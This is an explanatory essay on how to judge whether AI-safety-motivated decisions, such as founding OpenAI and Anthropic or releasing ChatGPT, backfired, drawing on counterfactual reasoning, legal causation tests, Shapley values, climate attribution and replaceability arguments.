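# Judging whether past AI strategy decisions backfired: counterfactual reconstruction and process tracing

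## What it means to say that a decision about AI backfired

For more than twenty years, some researchers, donors and company founders have feared that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do catastrophic harm, and have tried to lower the danger. They have founded laboratories that promised to be careful, given money to such laboratories, and published techniques for making AI systems behave better. Critics, some of them from the same circles, hold that several of these measures increased the danger. A decision *backfires* when it is meant to reduce a harm but leaves that harm greater than it would otherwise have been. This is hard to judge because nobody can observe what would have happened without the decision, and in AI many companies, inventions and governments were contributing to the same developments at once. Historians, lawyers and political scientists have long had the same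 difficulty in studying wars, accidents and policies, and their methods carry over to AI.

### One claim and four questions

The broadest charge of this kind is that people worried about AI risk started the AI race. A writer for Salon (2024) argued that "no group has done more to accelerate the race" than these people, whom the writer calls "the AI doomers". The race in question is towards AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, which means AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work. The writer says some of them helped found the companies now competing to build AGI, others supplied early money, and many later took jobs at the leading firms. The writer also says their papers, books and conferences spread the idea of AGI.

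Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said much the same about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for over two decades that powerful AI would probably kill everyone. According to TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), he is one of the founders of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers want. On 3 February 2023, in a tweet reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, with helping DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and with being "critical in the decision to start openai". The Spectator's *The end is nigh* adds that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. On OpenAI, though, it only quotes Altman, so that claim comes from him alone, and he may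 well have been needling a critic.

Whether any of this amounts to backfire depends on four separate questions, and people who argue about the charge are often answering different ones:

1. Did the decision lead to the outcome by the claimed route?
2. Would the outcome have come anyway, and if so, how much later?
3. Was the total effect bad?
4. Up to what date does the verdict count effects?

These questions need to be asked about a particular decision by particular people, such as the founding of OpenAI. Asking them about "the doomers" as a group makes little sense, because there is no definite way to imagine recent history without that group.

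The claim is roughly that warnings about AGI persuaded OpenAI's founders that it was coming, that they started a laboratory so that a better party would get there first, and that the laboratory's results pushed rivals to hurry, which left less time for safety. Documents support some of these links. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk, in an email that appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI began as a nonprofit that November and announced its plans in December, according to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with Musk. By February 2016 Musk was urging "a high sense of urgency" on the new team and warning that DeepMind, which Google owned, grew more likely to succeed every year.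 In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, included having "the best AI results each year" in his list of what OpenAI needed in order to build safe AGI. The founders therefore meant to compete from early on. But whether Google moved faster because of them cannot be established from OpenAI's emails, and the claim depends on that link as much as on the others.

If every link holds, the next step is to consider the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if nobody had taken the action. Lawyers use it in the *but-for test*, which asks whether the outcome would have occurred without the action. For AI, the answer depends heavily on how one describes the outcome. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (Hagey 2025, *The Optimist*). Suppose, purely for illustration, that without OpenAI a rival would have released an equally popular chatbot six months later. OpenAI then counts as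 a cause of the world having such a chatbot at the end of 2022, but not at the end of 2024, because the rival's would have existed by then. The test also gives the wrong answer when several causes were each enough to bring about the outcome, which philosophers call overdetermination.

When someone would probably have built a technology eventually, asking how much an action sped it up is more useful than asking whether the action caused it. *Speedup* is how much earlier something happened than it would have without the action. It equals T₀ − T₁, where T₁ is the date it happened and T₀ is the date it would otherwise have happened. In the invented case, the speedup is six months. An estimate of speedup also has to specify the event, because an action that brought chatbots forward by six months may not have brought transformative AI forward by the same amount. Forecasters use "transformative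 AI" to mean AI able to change the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did.

Any estimate of T₀ depends on what was holding the field back, and Sutskever's view of this shifted at OpenAI. In February 2016 he told Musk that top people produce the powerful ideas and that large computing clusters, though well worth having, matter less. By July 2017 he wrote that hardware limits which breakthroughs are possible and that, given enough of it, researchers would find the right algorithms. If his 2016 view was right, gathering a few exceptional people in one laboratory could have brought later steps forward a good deal. If progress instead follows the supply of computing power, one more laboratory changes the final date much less, although it may produce the intermediate systems sooner.

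A decision backfired if the harm that occurred, H₁, is greater than the harm that would have occurred without the decision, H₀. A speedup alone does not meet this definition. Comparing the present with 2015, when OpenAI began, does not settle whether founding it backfired. The race may be far fiercer now, but if it would have become just as fierce without OpenAI, the founding did not backfire in that respect.

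*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement, to which many people worried about AI belong, imagines the missing H₀ as a world in which AI arrives later but the last stretch of development goes faster. Nobody takes AGI seriously, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Language models reach the public in 2025 as dull office software. Vendors see little reason to pay for training on human preferences, and serious investment starts years later than it really did. Then firms discover that scaling up models is worth the money. By the beginning of 2027 they are putting billions of dollars into models, using 2027 hardware rather than 2024 hardware, and almost nobody is watching for misbehaviour.

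Salon's writer and the story's narrator agree that the safety-minded laboratories accelerated progress, but disagree about whether a slower start would have been safer. The story does not settle that question, and its narrator admits that none of it is evidence. Some of its events also have little to do with the absence of a safety movement. For instance, pressure from European antitrust regulators helps push the monopoly maker of advanced chip-printing machines to license its technology, which contributes to the late surge. The story does show that someone can consistently accept a speedup of years and deny that it amounted to a backfire.

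Whether a decision backfired also depends on which harm one measures. Founding OpenAI may have made it less likely that Google would reach AGI alone, but it may also have left less time for safety work.

H₁ and H₀ also need an end date, because the verdict can depend on when the comparison stops. In July 2017 OpenAI had 55 staff and 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, while Sutskever said Google Brain, one of Google's AI teams, had around 100,000. Anyone judging then, five years before ChatGPT, would have struggled to hold OpenAI responsible for the pace of the field.

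The verdict on OpenAI's safeguards also depends on the date at which the assessment ends. In November 2015 Altman planned bylaws that would bar the company from releasing a technology that might compromise the safety of humanity unless the board consented. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a profit-making company within the nonprofit. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, and within days he was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were gone, as Hagey recounts. An assessment that ends in 2016 includes the promise of a board veto but not what happened in 2023 when the board tried to use its power. A *sign reversal* occurs when moving the closing date changes a verdict from good to bad, or from bad to good.

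### Effects that follow an action and effects that depend on it

Arguments about the total effect often go wrong because the word "led" can mean two things. An effect is *downstream* of an action if the action was part of the chain of events that produced it. It is a *counterfactual* effect only if it would have been absent, smaller, or later without the action. Many downstream effects would have happened anyway through other causes.

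Public alarm about AI is a good test case. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) recounts that in 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the dangers of AI, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him for work on deep learning, turned to campaigning. Suppose that the release of ChatGPT set off much of the wider alarm that year, but that a rival would otherwise have released a similar chatbot six months later. The alarm would then also have come six months later, at the same stage of the technology. In that case OpenAI brought both the warning and the danger forward by six months, the public gained no extra time to prepare, and OpenAI's defenders would be wrong to count the alarm as a benefit of the release. Critics make the same mistake in reverse when they blame OpenAI for every misuse of chatbots since 2022, including misuse that a rival's product would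 have made possible.

The defender has two decent answers. First, perhaps people became alarmed only because ChatGPT and the more capable GPT-4 came out so close together, and gradual releases from cautious firms would have alarmed nobody. In that case the alarm does depend on what OpenAI did. Second, perhaps researchers could do little useful safety work until they had language models to study. If so, a company that brought forward the first such models and transformative AI by the same amount did not shorten the time for that work. Both answers may be true, but they are also claims about a world without OpenAI and need as much support as the accusation does.

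### Harm, wisdom and blame

Salon's writer calls the history a "great irony", which fairly describes good intentions with a bad result. Critics often go further and treat a harmful decision as foolish or culpable. Judging whether a decision caused harm means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, using everything now known. Whether it was wise depends only on what its makers knew, or could readily have found out, at the time. To assign blame, we must also consider their motives, the alternatives open to them, and how far the harm came about through other people's free choices.

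These judgements can easily differ for the same decision. If a laboratory carelessly releases a dangerous model one day before a rival releases an equivalent, it deserves blame for acting recklessly, although the release changed almost nothing. Yudkowsky's case is nearly the reverse if Altman's tweet is accurate, because he helped to cause the acceleration by warning against it. Whether he acted wisely depends partly on whether he should have foreseen that some readers would take up the project he feared. Those readers also made their own choice, which affects how much of the blame can be his.

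Whether founding OpenAI was wise by the standards of 2015 depends partly on whether its founders weighed the risks. Readers disagreed about that in the comments under *OpenAI Email Archives*, a copy of the same collection on the forum LessWrong. One had read leaked emails from people in similar situations and concluded that such people never sit down to weigh the arguments, even at the highest level. Another called this overstated and replied that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI that surpasses human beings, and had both met Bostrom at least once in 2015. Altman had also published reflective posts on AGI that year. The reply is more convincing because it concerns OpenAI's founders themselves, while the first reader generalised from other people's records. Even if the founders never mentioned the risks in OpenAI's published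 emails, that would be weak evidence about what they discussed in person, because someone selected which emails became public through a lawsuit and the company's blog posts.

However, thinking about a decision does not make it a good one. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, presents the case for a single team with a clear lead. Such a team could study safety at its own pace and deploy nothing until it was confident, whereas firms in a race would have little time for long-term worries. By that reasoning, nobody should create a second laboratory. Altman started from the premise that Google would be the team in the lead and that this was undesirable. Whether founding OpenAI was wise therefore depends on how much trust Google deserved in 2015, and on whether the founders could have foreseen that a second serious entrant would encourage a third.

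Some people in AI feared a race early on. Alexander documents that Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, was debating the risks of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013. In July 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said in a podcast interview that he feared an "arms race" in which companies would neglect safety. The same year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories. Hedley later recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company would win.

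Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI and in 2021 founded Anthropic, which became another competitor. Alexander uses Amodei's history to show that his warnings are sincere, and it does weaken any charge of bad faith. Amodei also cannot claim that nobody foresaw the danger, since he described it four years beforehand. But this history doesn't help determine whether Anthropic made the race worse.

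### Eight decisions

Arguments about backfire in AI often concern the same few decisions, which had mixed aims. For example, OpenAI had commercial and scientific ambitions in releasing ChatGPT, alongside any safety motive, and the release could have backfired only to the extent that OpenAI meant it to reduce a harm.

Even the aim of Altman's dismissal was unclear at first. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, the board said only that he had not been "consistently candid", and rumours ranged from an effective altruist plot to a bid for control by Sutskever. The reviewer thinks two later books settle the matter and point to a habit of dishonesty on Altman's part. If so, the board was presumably trying to avoid losing its ability to oversee the company, and a test for backfire should begin with that aim.

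| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| November–December 2015 | Altman, Musk and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory and announce it. |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, makes a grant to OpenAI. |
| From 2017 | Researchers develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. |
| 2020 | OpenAI publishes its work on GPT-3, a large language model. |
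| 2021 | Amodei and other former OpenAI staff found Anthropic. |
| October 2022 | The US government restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public. |
| 17 November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days. |

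## How to assign causation when several causes were each enough

Google already owned DeepMind when Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI, and OpenAI had already published its work on GPT-3 when Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic. If someone accuses one of these companies of starting the AI race, its defenders can answer that the others would have raced anyway. Under the but-for test, that defense may clear each company in turn, so that none counts as having started the race. Lawyers and philosophers faced this problem long before AI and have developed several ways to handle it. Some identify causes, others divide responsibility, and only a few help decide whether an action backfired.

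### Two ways the but-for test fails

In a simple case of *overdetermination*, two campers leave fires burning on opposite sides of a dry wood. The fires meet and destroy a cabin that either fire would have destroyed alone. If only one camper had left a fire, the cabin would still have burned, so neither camper is a but-for cause.

*Preemption* occurs when one cause stops another from producing the same effect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had stood. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so the shattering does not depend on her throw even though her rock broke the bottle.

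When several causes were each enough to produce an outcome, an investigator has to find out which ones contributed to it. If two fires reach a cabin together and either would have destroyed it, both contributed. But if two people throw rocks at a bottle and the first rock breaks it, the second contributed nothing, although it would have broken the bottle otherwise. With AI, the investigator has to find out whether a rival's project helped to produce the race or would have done so only if the other causes had been absent.

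### Sufficient sets: INUS and NESS

The philosopher J. L. Mackie observed that a cause is rarely enough on its own. A short circuit burns a house down only if something flammable is nearby and no sprinkler puts the fire out. These conditions are sufficient together, but not without the short circuit. The set is unnecessary, because an arsonist could also have burned the house down. Mackie called such a cause an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. The short circuit has to be necessary only within its own set, so it still counts as a cause even if an arsonist was waiting to burn the house down anyway.

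Lawyers have a close relative of this idea. As *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts, Richard Wright built on Mackie and on the legal theorists Hart and Honoré when he defined a cause in 1985 as a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, or NESS. To apply the test:

1. List the conditions that actually held.
2. Pick out a set of them that was enough to produce the outcome.
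3. Remove the suspected cause from that set. If the remainder is no longer enough, the suspect was a cause.

The first camper's fire, the dry wood and the wind were together sufficient to destroy the cabin, and the wood and wind would not have been sufficient without the fire. The same is true of the second camper's fire, so both campers caused the loss of the cabin.

Preemption takes more care. Suppose someone drinks a fatal dose of poison and an assassin shoots them before it works. The poison seems to belong to a sufficient set of conditions, but that set also requires the victim to live long enough for the poison to act, which didn't happen. Only the set containing the shot is complete. On a lawyers' mailing list, Neyers (2004), in *Loss of a Chance et al*, pointed out that anyone using NESS as Wright explains it must first decide whether the causes overlapped or one preempted the other.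 NESS cannot settle that question, so the answer has to come from evidence about the order of events.

Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, wrote that most legal scholars regarded the test as an improvement on Hart and Honoré's account, and that no critic had undermined its central idea. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reported that academics generally accept the test and that courts that know of it increasingly do too, though he was describing the reception of his own theory. Yet Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, still call the but-for criterion dominant in philosophy, law and economics.

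When applied to AI, NESS counts things as causes too easily. If each of ten laboratories had enough money, staff and computing power to set off a race, all ten count as causes. A small supplier also qualifies if its chips were necessary to some set of conditions that was barely sufficient to start the race. The test does not measure how much each cause mattered, and Wright treats dividing liability as separate from causation.

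### Holding the back-up cause still

Interventionists, who include some philosophers of history, understand a causal claim as a claim about how one thing would change if somebody reached in and altered another. They write down how each event depends on the others. For the bottle, the encyclopedia gives these equations, in which 1 means that an event happens and 0 that it does not:

- Suzy's rock hits = Suzy throws
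- Billy's rock hits = Billy throws, and Suzy's rock does not hit
- The bottle shatters = Suzy's rock hits, or Billy's rock hits

If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have hit the bottle and shattered it anyway, so the but-for test wrongly implies that her throw was not a cause. The interventionist therefore keeps Billy's rock from hitting, as actually happened, and then removes Suzy's throw. The bottle now survives, so her throw was a cause. To test Billy's throw, the interventionist keeps Suzy's rock hitting and removes his throw. The bottle still shatters, so his throw was not a cause.

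When two fires reach a cabin together and either would have destroyed it, holding the second fire at its actual value doesn't show that the first was a cause, because the cabin would have burned anyway. Older versions of the test let the investigator remove the second fire before examining the first, which makes each fire a cause. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's modified definition, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts, holds the surrounding events at their actual values. Under that rule, the two fires together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

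In the invented case of a rival whose chatbot was six months behind ChatGPT, the proper contrast to OpenAI's releasing ChatGPT is OpenAI's not releasing it. If one also treats the rival's chatbot as absent, as it was in November 2022, OpenAI's release comes out as the cause. Comparing OpenAI's release with the rival's could instead lead someone to conclude that OpenAI caused nothing, because the public gets a chatbot either way. Jeong (2025), in *When to Use Counterfactuals in Causal Historiography*, warns historians against this kind of comparison, which uses a preempted event as the contrast.

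But that move assumes away the rival's later chatbot, and the argument about backfire is largely about what rivals would have done. To show that a decision backfired, we have to show that it made a difference, not merely that it was a cause. *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History* makes a similar distinction: historians' what-if questions find events that made a difference, which are not always the causes that philosophers look for. Some historians credit the Greek naval victory over Persia at Salamis in 480 BC with the rise of the West. If the Athenians could have fled to Sicily and kept their culture alive there, the battle might still have been the actual cause of that rise, but it would not have made the difference. The paper concludes that difference-making suits historians better when they want to know how significant a person was or whether a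 policy worked. An AI laboratory can likewise be an actual cause of a race even if its founding left the world no worse off.

### Is hastening the same as causing?

Many disputes about AI concern events that were probably coming anyway. A murderer only brings forward a death that would have happened eventually, but we still say the murderer caused it. One way to explain this is to define an event by when and how it happened. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would still have shattered, but later, so it would have been a different event. By this standard, OpenAI caused the November 2022 release of ChatGPT even if another chatbot would have come out six months later.

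The philosopher David Lewis thought this counted too many things as causes. If a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, eating dinner changes the time and manner of the death, so dinner would count as a cause. In 2000 he proposed a theory based on *influence*: one event causes another if altering when, how or whether the first happened would alter when, how or whether the second did, or if a chain of such influences connects them. Under this theory, hastening an outcome is one way of causing it. If Suzy had thrown a little sooner, the bottle would have shattered sooner, but small changes to Billy's throw would have made no difference.

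Lewis's theory also counts delaying an outcome as causing it, which is harder to accept. Jonathan Bennett imagined December rain that delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences the fire, but few people would say it caused the fire. Similarly, if a cautious laboratory persuaded its rivals to wait a year, Lewis's theory would count the laboratory among the causes of the race that followed.

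Some philosophers avoid the problem by stating what each event is being compared with. On their view, a causal claim has the form "this rather than that caused this rather than that". Northcott (2021) argues in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation* that a simple counterfactual theory can survive preemption if understood this way, but grants that intuition goes against it in some cases. Some psychological evidence also supports paying attention to detail. *A question of detail* (2021) found that people's choice of the actual cause matched counterfactuals about the specific event as it happened, and diverged only from less specific counterfactuals.

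In the invented case, then, OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT rather than hold it back caused the public to have a popular chatbot in November 2022 rather than in May 2023. People can accept this claim whether or not they think hastening an event counts as causing it.

### Three laboratories and one race

Suppose three laboratories, A, B and C, all act, and any one of them acting would have been enough to start a race. If a race is scored as 1 and no race as 0, the counterfactual effect of each laboratory is 0, because the race would still have begun without it. Their joint effect is 1, because there would have been no race if all three had stayed out.

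The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing what a group achieves among its members, gives a different answer. It is the amount each laboratory adds when the laboratories arrive one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. Three laboratories can arrive in six orders. Whichever comes first starts the race and gets 1, and the later arrivals add nothing. Each laboratory comes first in two of the six orders, so its average contribution is 2/6, or one third.

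A laboratory's one-third share does not measure how much of the race it could have prevented. If the race had needed all three laboratories, the last to arrive would get the credit in every order, and each would again have one third. But in that case, any one of them could have stopped the race by staying out. The shares are equal in both cases because the laboratories have equal roles.

Real laboratories aren't independent in this way. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so a world without OpenAI might well not have had Anthropic either. Suppose a race requires two laboratories, and C can exist only if B does, because B's former staff started it. Without B, there is no C, and A has nobody to race against.

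| What it takes to start the race | Effect of removing A, B or C alone | Shapley values of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Any one laboratory | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| All three laboratories | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Any two, but C exists only if B does | 0, 1, 0 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |

A founder deciding whether to open laboratory B needs the middle column, which gives the effect of that decision given how the others would have behaved. A government able to restrain all three laboratories at once needs the joint effect, which is 1 in every row. The Shapley value is useful for dividing a bill or blame, because the shares always add up to the whole. Only the middle column helps to show whether a single founding backfired. In the first row none did, even though the three together produced the race.

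### The dispute among effective altruists

Effective altruists have debated how to measure each person's impact when several people contribute to a result. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that the plain counterfactual leads to paradoxes when several parties are involved and that the Shapley value does better. He admits to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship".

The best argument for the Shapley value is that it avoids double counting. Suppose a project worth 100 needs two funders, and each must pay 60. Each can correctly reason that the project would fail without its money, and so count a benefit of 100 against a cost of 60. If both pay, they spend 120 in total to get 100. The Shapley value credits each funder with only 50, less than the 60 it would pay, so funders who use it would correctly decline. The EA Forum's reference entry *Shapley values* recommends the measure as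 an adjustment for coordination problems of this kind. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes further and calls it the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate.

Sceptics reply that Shapley values help assign credit after the fact but seldom help decide what to do. Suppose either funder could pay for the whole project alone, at a cost of 40. If both pay, each again has a Shapley value of 50, which is more than 40, but the second 40 bought nothing. A funder who knows that the other has already paid should keep its money, because the counterfactual value of a second payment is zero. In the earlier example, the funders would have avoided the loss by treating their two payments as a single decision. For a group that decides as one, the Shapley value and the counterfactual value are equal.

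The sceptics seem right about choices, and the enthusiasts seem right about bookkeeping. Reasoning about small additions raises a separate worry. Côté and Steuwer (2022) argue in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* that the movement's methods for assessing charities assume that benefits vary smoothly with the scale of an intervention, which is often false. The assumption fails for a race that starts once enough laboratories join, because most additions have no effect and one has a large effect, so the average describes neither.

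### The probability of necessity

The examples so far assume that everyone knows exactly what starts a race. In practice, an observer might believe only that an action raised the chance of a race from 60% to 80%. Given that the action was taken and the race happened, the *probability of necessity*, a term from computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the chance that the race would not have happened without the action.

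Picture 100 histories that are alike up to the decision. If nobody acts, 60 of them have a race, and if somebody does, 80 have one. Assume that the action never prevents a race. The 60 histories that would have had one anyway are then all among the 80, which leaves 20 that needed the action. Given that a race followed the action, the chance that the action was necessary is

(0.8 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 25%.

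This formula assumes that 60% is how often a race would have happened in the same circumstances without the action. Founders tend to start laboratories when a field is already heating up, so comparing years with and without new laboratories would mix up the effect of the founding with the conditions that prompted it. The formula also assumes that the action never prevented a race that would otherwise have happened. If founding a careful laboratory sometimes calms rivals and sometimes provokes them, the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 25% to 50%. It would be 50% if the 40 histories out of 100 that have no race without the action were all among the 80 that have one with it.

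The calculation also doesn't account for hastening. If the action made all 60 races start two years earlier, the formula would still count them as races that would have happened without it.

Civil courts in some countries ask whether the defendant's conduct *more likely than not* caused a particular person's injury. If the only evidence is the risk with and without the conduct, the probability of necessity must exceed 50%, which happens only when the conduct more than doubles the risk. Lawyers in cases about toxic substances therefore look for a doubling of risk. If the conduct triples the risk, the probability is two thirds, and some proposals for climate liability would make polluters pay in proportion to this probability rather than all or nothing.

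This standard is demanding when applied to AI. If a race was 60% likely anyway, an action that made it certain would have a probability of necessity of only 40%. To conclude from chances alone that a founding was probably needed for the race, one must believe that a race was less than 50% likely without it. Wright and Puppe hold that legal proof generally requires a warranted belief that the fact is true, not just a statistic about similar cases. Evidence about the particular case, such as a memo in which a rival's executives explain why they hurried, could move the figure far from 25%.

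### What climate scientists can do that historians of AI cannot

Climate scientists face a severe form of the many-causes problem because thousands of firms add to the same warming. They use *leave-one-out attribution*, a but-for test in which they run a climate model with everyone's emissions, run it again without one firm's, and treat the difference as that firm's contribution.

*Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) estimates the income lost to extreme heat caused by the emissions of each of 111 fossil fuel companies. Callahan and Mankin converted each company's emissions into global warming using a simple climate model, which they ran 1,001 times with different settings. From the warming they calculated how much hotter the five hottest days of the year had become in each region, and from that the income lost. The heat from all 111 companies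 cost the world economy $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020 (90% range $12 trillion to $49 trillion). Chevron's share was $1.98 trillion ($0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion).

The losses from each company can be added together because damage rises almost linearly with emissions, by about $834 billion for each extra percentage point of the world total. Removing the five largest companies one at a time gives losses that add up to about $9.4 trillion, compared with about $9 trillion for removing all five together. If three laboratories were each enough to start a race, removing any one would not prevent it, so their separate effects add up to 0, but removing all three would prevent it, so their joint effect is 1.

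Single heatwaves look more like the laboratories. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) covers 213 heatwaves and 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement. Those producers account for 0.67 °C of the roughly 1.30 °C of warming by 2023. Each producer's emissions alone were enough to make possible 16 to 53 heatwaves, depending on the producer, that would have been virtually impossible in the preindustrial climate. Even the smallest producer was enough for 16, so many of these heatwaves had a large number of causes that were each sufficient. Yet each producer added only 0 to 0.18 °C to the intensity of any heatwave. Scientific American reports that many of the single-producer estimates remain very uncertain, largely because the most extreme heatwaves are so rare.

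Historians of AI have no comparable data for such a model. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it, and public records let researchers estimate each producer's emissions back to 1854, but there is no agreed unit for a laboratory's contribution to a race. Climate modellers can also compare their simulations with measured temperatures, and Callahan and Mankin estimated heat damage using data from many regions over nearly four decades. AI has had only one race, so nobody can check a model of it against others.

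Even the climate studies leave out how people respond. Callahan and Mankin hold the oil market constant, so they do not consider whether another company would have sold the oil if Chevron hadn't. They can still say what Chevron's own emissions did to the climate, because that is a question of physics. But removing OpenAI from history changes hardly anything except through people's responses: where Sutskever would have worked, whether Google would have released a chatbot, and where the investors would have put their money.

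## Would someone else have done it anyway?

*Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing, how soon, and how similarly. Defenders of a laboratory or a technique usually appeal to it when critics say that the decision backfired. Spelled out, their argument runs:

1. The effect of an action is the difference between what happens if somebody takes it and what would have happened otherwise.
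2. If this person had not taken it, someone else would have.
3. The other person's action would have had much the same results at much the same time.
4. So this person's action had almost no effect.

Some people add that if an action has almost no effect, its effects cannot make it wrong. Defenders usually leave the third step unstated, and most of the argument's problems start with that step.

### From chemical weapons to career advice

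*It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Glover 1975) imagines a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that his country ought to drop the research but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. A hired killer or a police torturer could say the same, since a regime can always find another. Few people would accept this defence from them, but Glover thought it was very hard to refute for anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences.

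Glover replied that the scientist had left out some consequences. If the scientist refuses the weapons job, he can look for more useful research, whereas whoever replaces him may never have cared whether the work was useful. Colleagues who respect him may think less of weapons research, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admitted that these side effects won't always be enough to justify refusing. A scientist with little influence, a large family and no other prospect of a job might do less harm overall by accepting.

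Parfit applied similar reasoning to good deeds in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a rescuer can save either J's life or K's arm. Someone else will certainly save J if she doesn't, but nobody else can save K's arm. She should save the arm, because J will live either way. The same reasoning also has the troubling implication that if two people shoot a man at once and either shot would have killed him, neither has harmed him. Parfit avoided this conclusion by adding that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. He later retracted this in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), writing that "the mistake was mine" and that nobody ever needs to appeal to what people do together. This dispute matters for blame but doesn't change the test for backfire.

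80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers, turned the argument into practical advice. Its standard example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Someone else would probably have taken the surgeon's job, so the surgeon's effect is smaller than 100 lives. MacAskill (2014) gave the idea an academic defence and argued that every moral theory should give some weight to whether an action makes a difference. Todd (2012) pointed out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that comparing yourself with your replacement is not enough, because the replacement would have left another post, which a third person would have filled, and so on.

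In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours retreated from the view that a person's direct impact is typically near zero. It admitted that it had sometimes suggested this and had used it as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. It argued that an employer may find nobody else at the same salary, that the top candidate may be much better than the next, and that the person who loses out is free to do something else. Replaceability therefore makes someone's real effect smaller than it looks, but the argument doesn't establish how much smaller, and even half of a large harm may be serious. 80,000 Hours apologised, partly because it feared that it had discouraged people from taking valuable jobs.

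### How likely, how soon and how similar

The claim that "someone else would have done it" conflates how likely a replacement was, how much later it would have appeared, and how different it would have been. People who agree on the likelihood can still disagree about whether the action mattered.

Take an invented case in which everyone accepts that a rival would eventually have built a technique that one laboratory published. They give a 30% chance that the rival would have arrived three months later, 50% that it would have taken a year, and 20% that it would have taken three years. The expected speedup, in months, is

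(0.3 × 3) + (0.5 × 12) + (0.2 × 36) = 0.9 + 6 + 7.2 = 14.1.

The technique was inevitable, but the laboratory still brought it forward by more than a year on average. Someone who defends the decision by saying that a rival would "probably" have developed the technique within a year is right, since the chance of that was 80%. But this defense ignores the 20% chance of a long wait, which accounts for over half of the expected speedup.

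If there is any chance that nobody else would ever have done it, the expected speedup is infinite unless the calculation has an end date. Suppose there is a 5% chance that no rival would have appeared within ten years, and this is counted as a ten-year delay. If the other possibilities keep their relative proportions, the expected speedup rises to (0.95 × 14.1) + (0.05 × 120), or about 19.4 months.

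The harm of arriving early can be offset if the replacement would have been worse. Suppose that everyone uses whichever version arrives first, that the laboratory's careful version does 8 units of harm a month, and that the rival's would have done 10. During the 14.1 months before the rival's version would have appeared, the careful version adds about 113 units of harm. After that it prevents 2 units a month, so it breaks even after about another 56 months. A safety-minded laboratory that arrives early can therefore still do good, provided that its version is safer and stays safer for years. If the versions are equally harmful, it never offsets the early harm.

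### Missing scientists

Nobody can rerun history with one researcher removed and everything else unchanged. The closest scientific evidence is the record of independent discoveries and of researchers who died early.

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), by the sociologist Robert Merton, reports on 264 such cases that he examined with Elinor Barber, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and 34 had more. Merton thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern. A list of multiple discoveries can't establish this on its own, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person came near. Merton answered that many discoveries credited to one person had a second discoverer, who dropped the work on learning that someone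 else had published. That is plausible, but it also makes the claim hard to refute.

These lists are much better evidence that a replacement would have come than that it would have come soon. Newton worked out the calculus in the mid-1660s and Leibniz about ten years later. Darwin had the idea of natural selection in 1838, and Wallace reached it in 1858. We know about those gaps only because Newton and Darwin delayed publishing. Had they published at once, the later discoverer would probably have read about the idea, and we wouldn't know how long an independent discovery would have taken.

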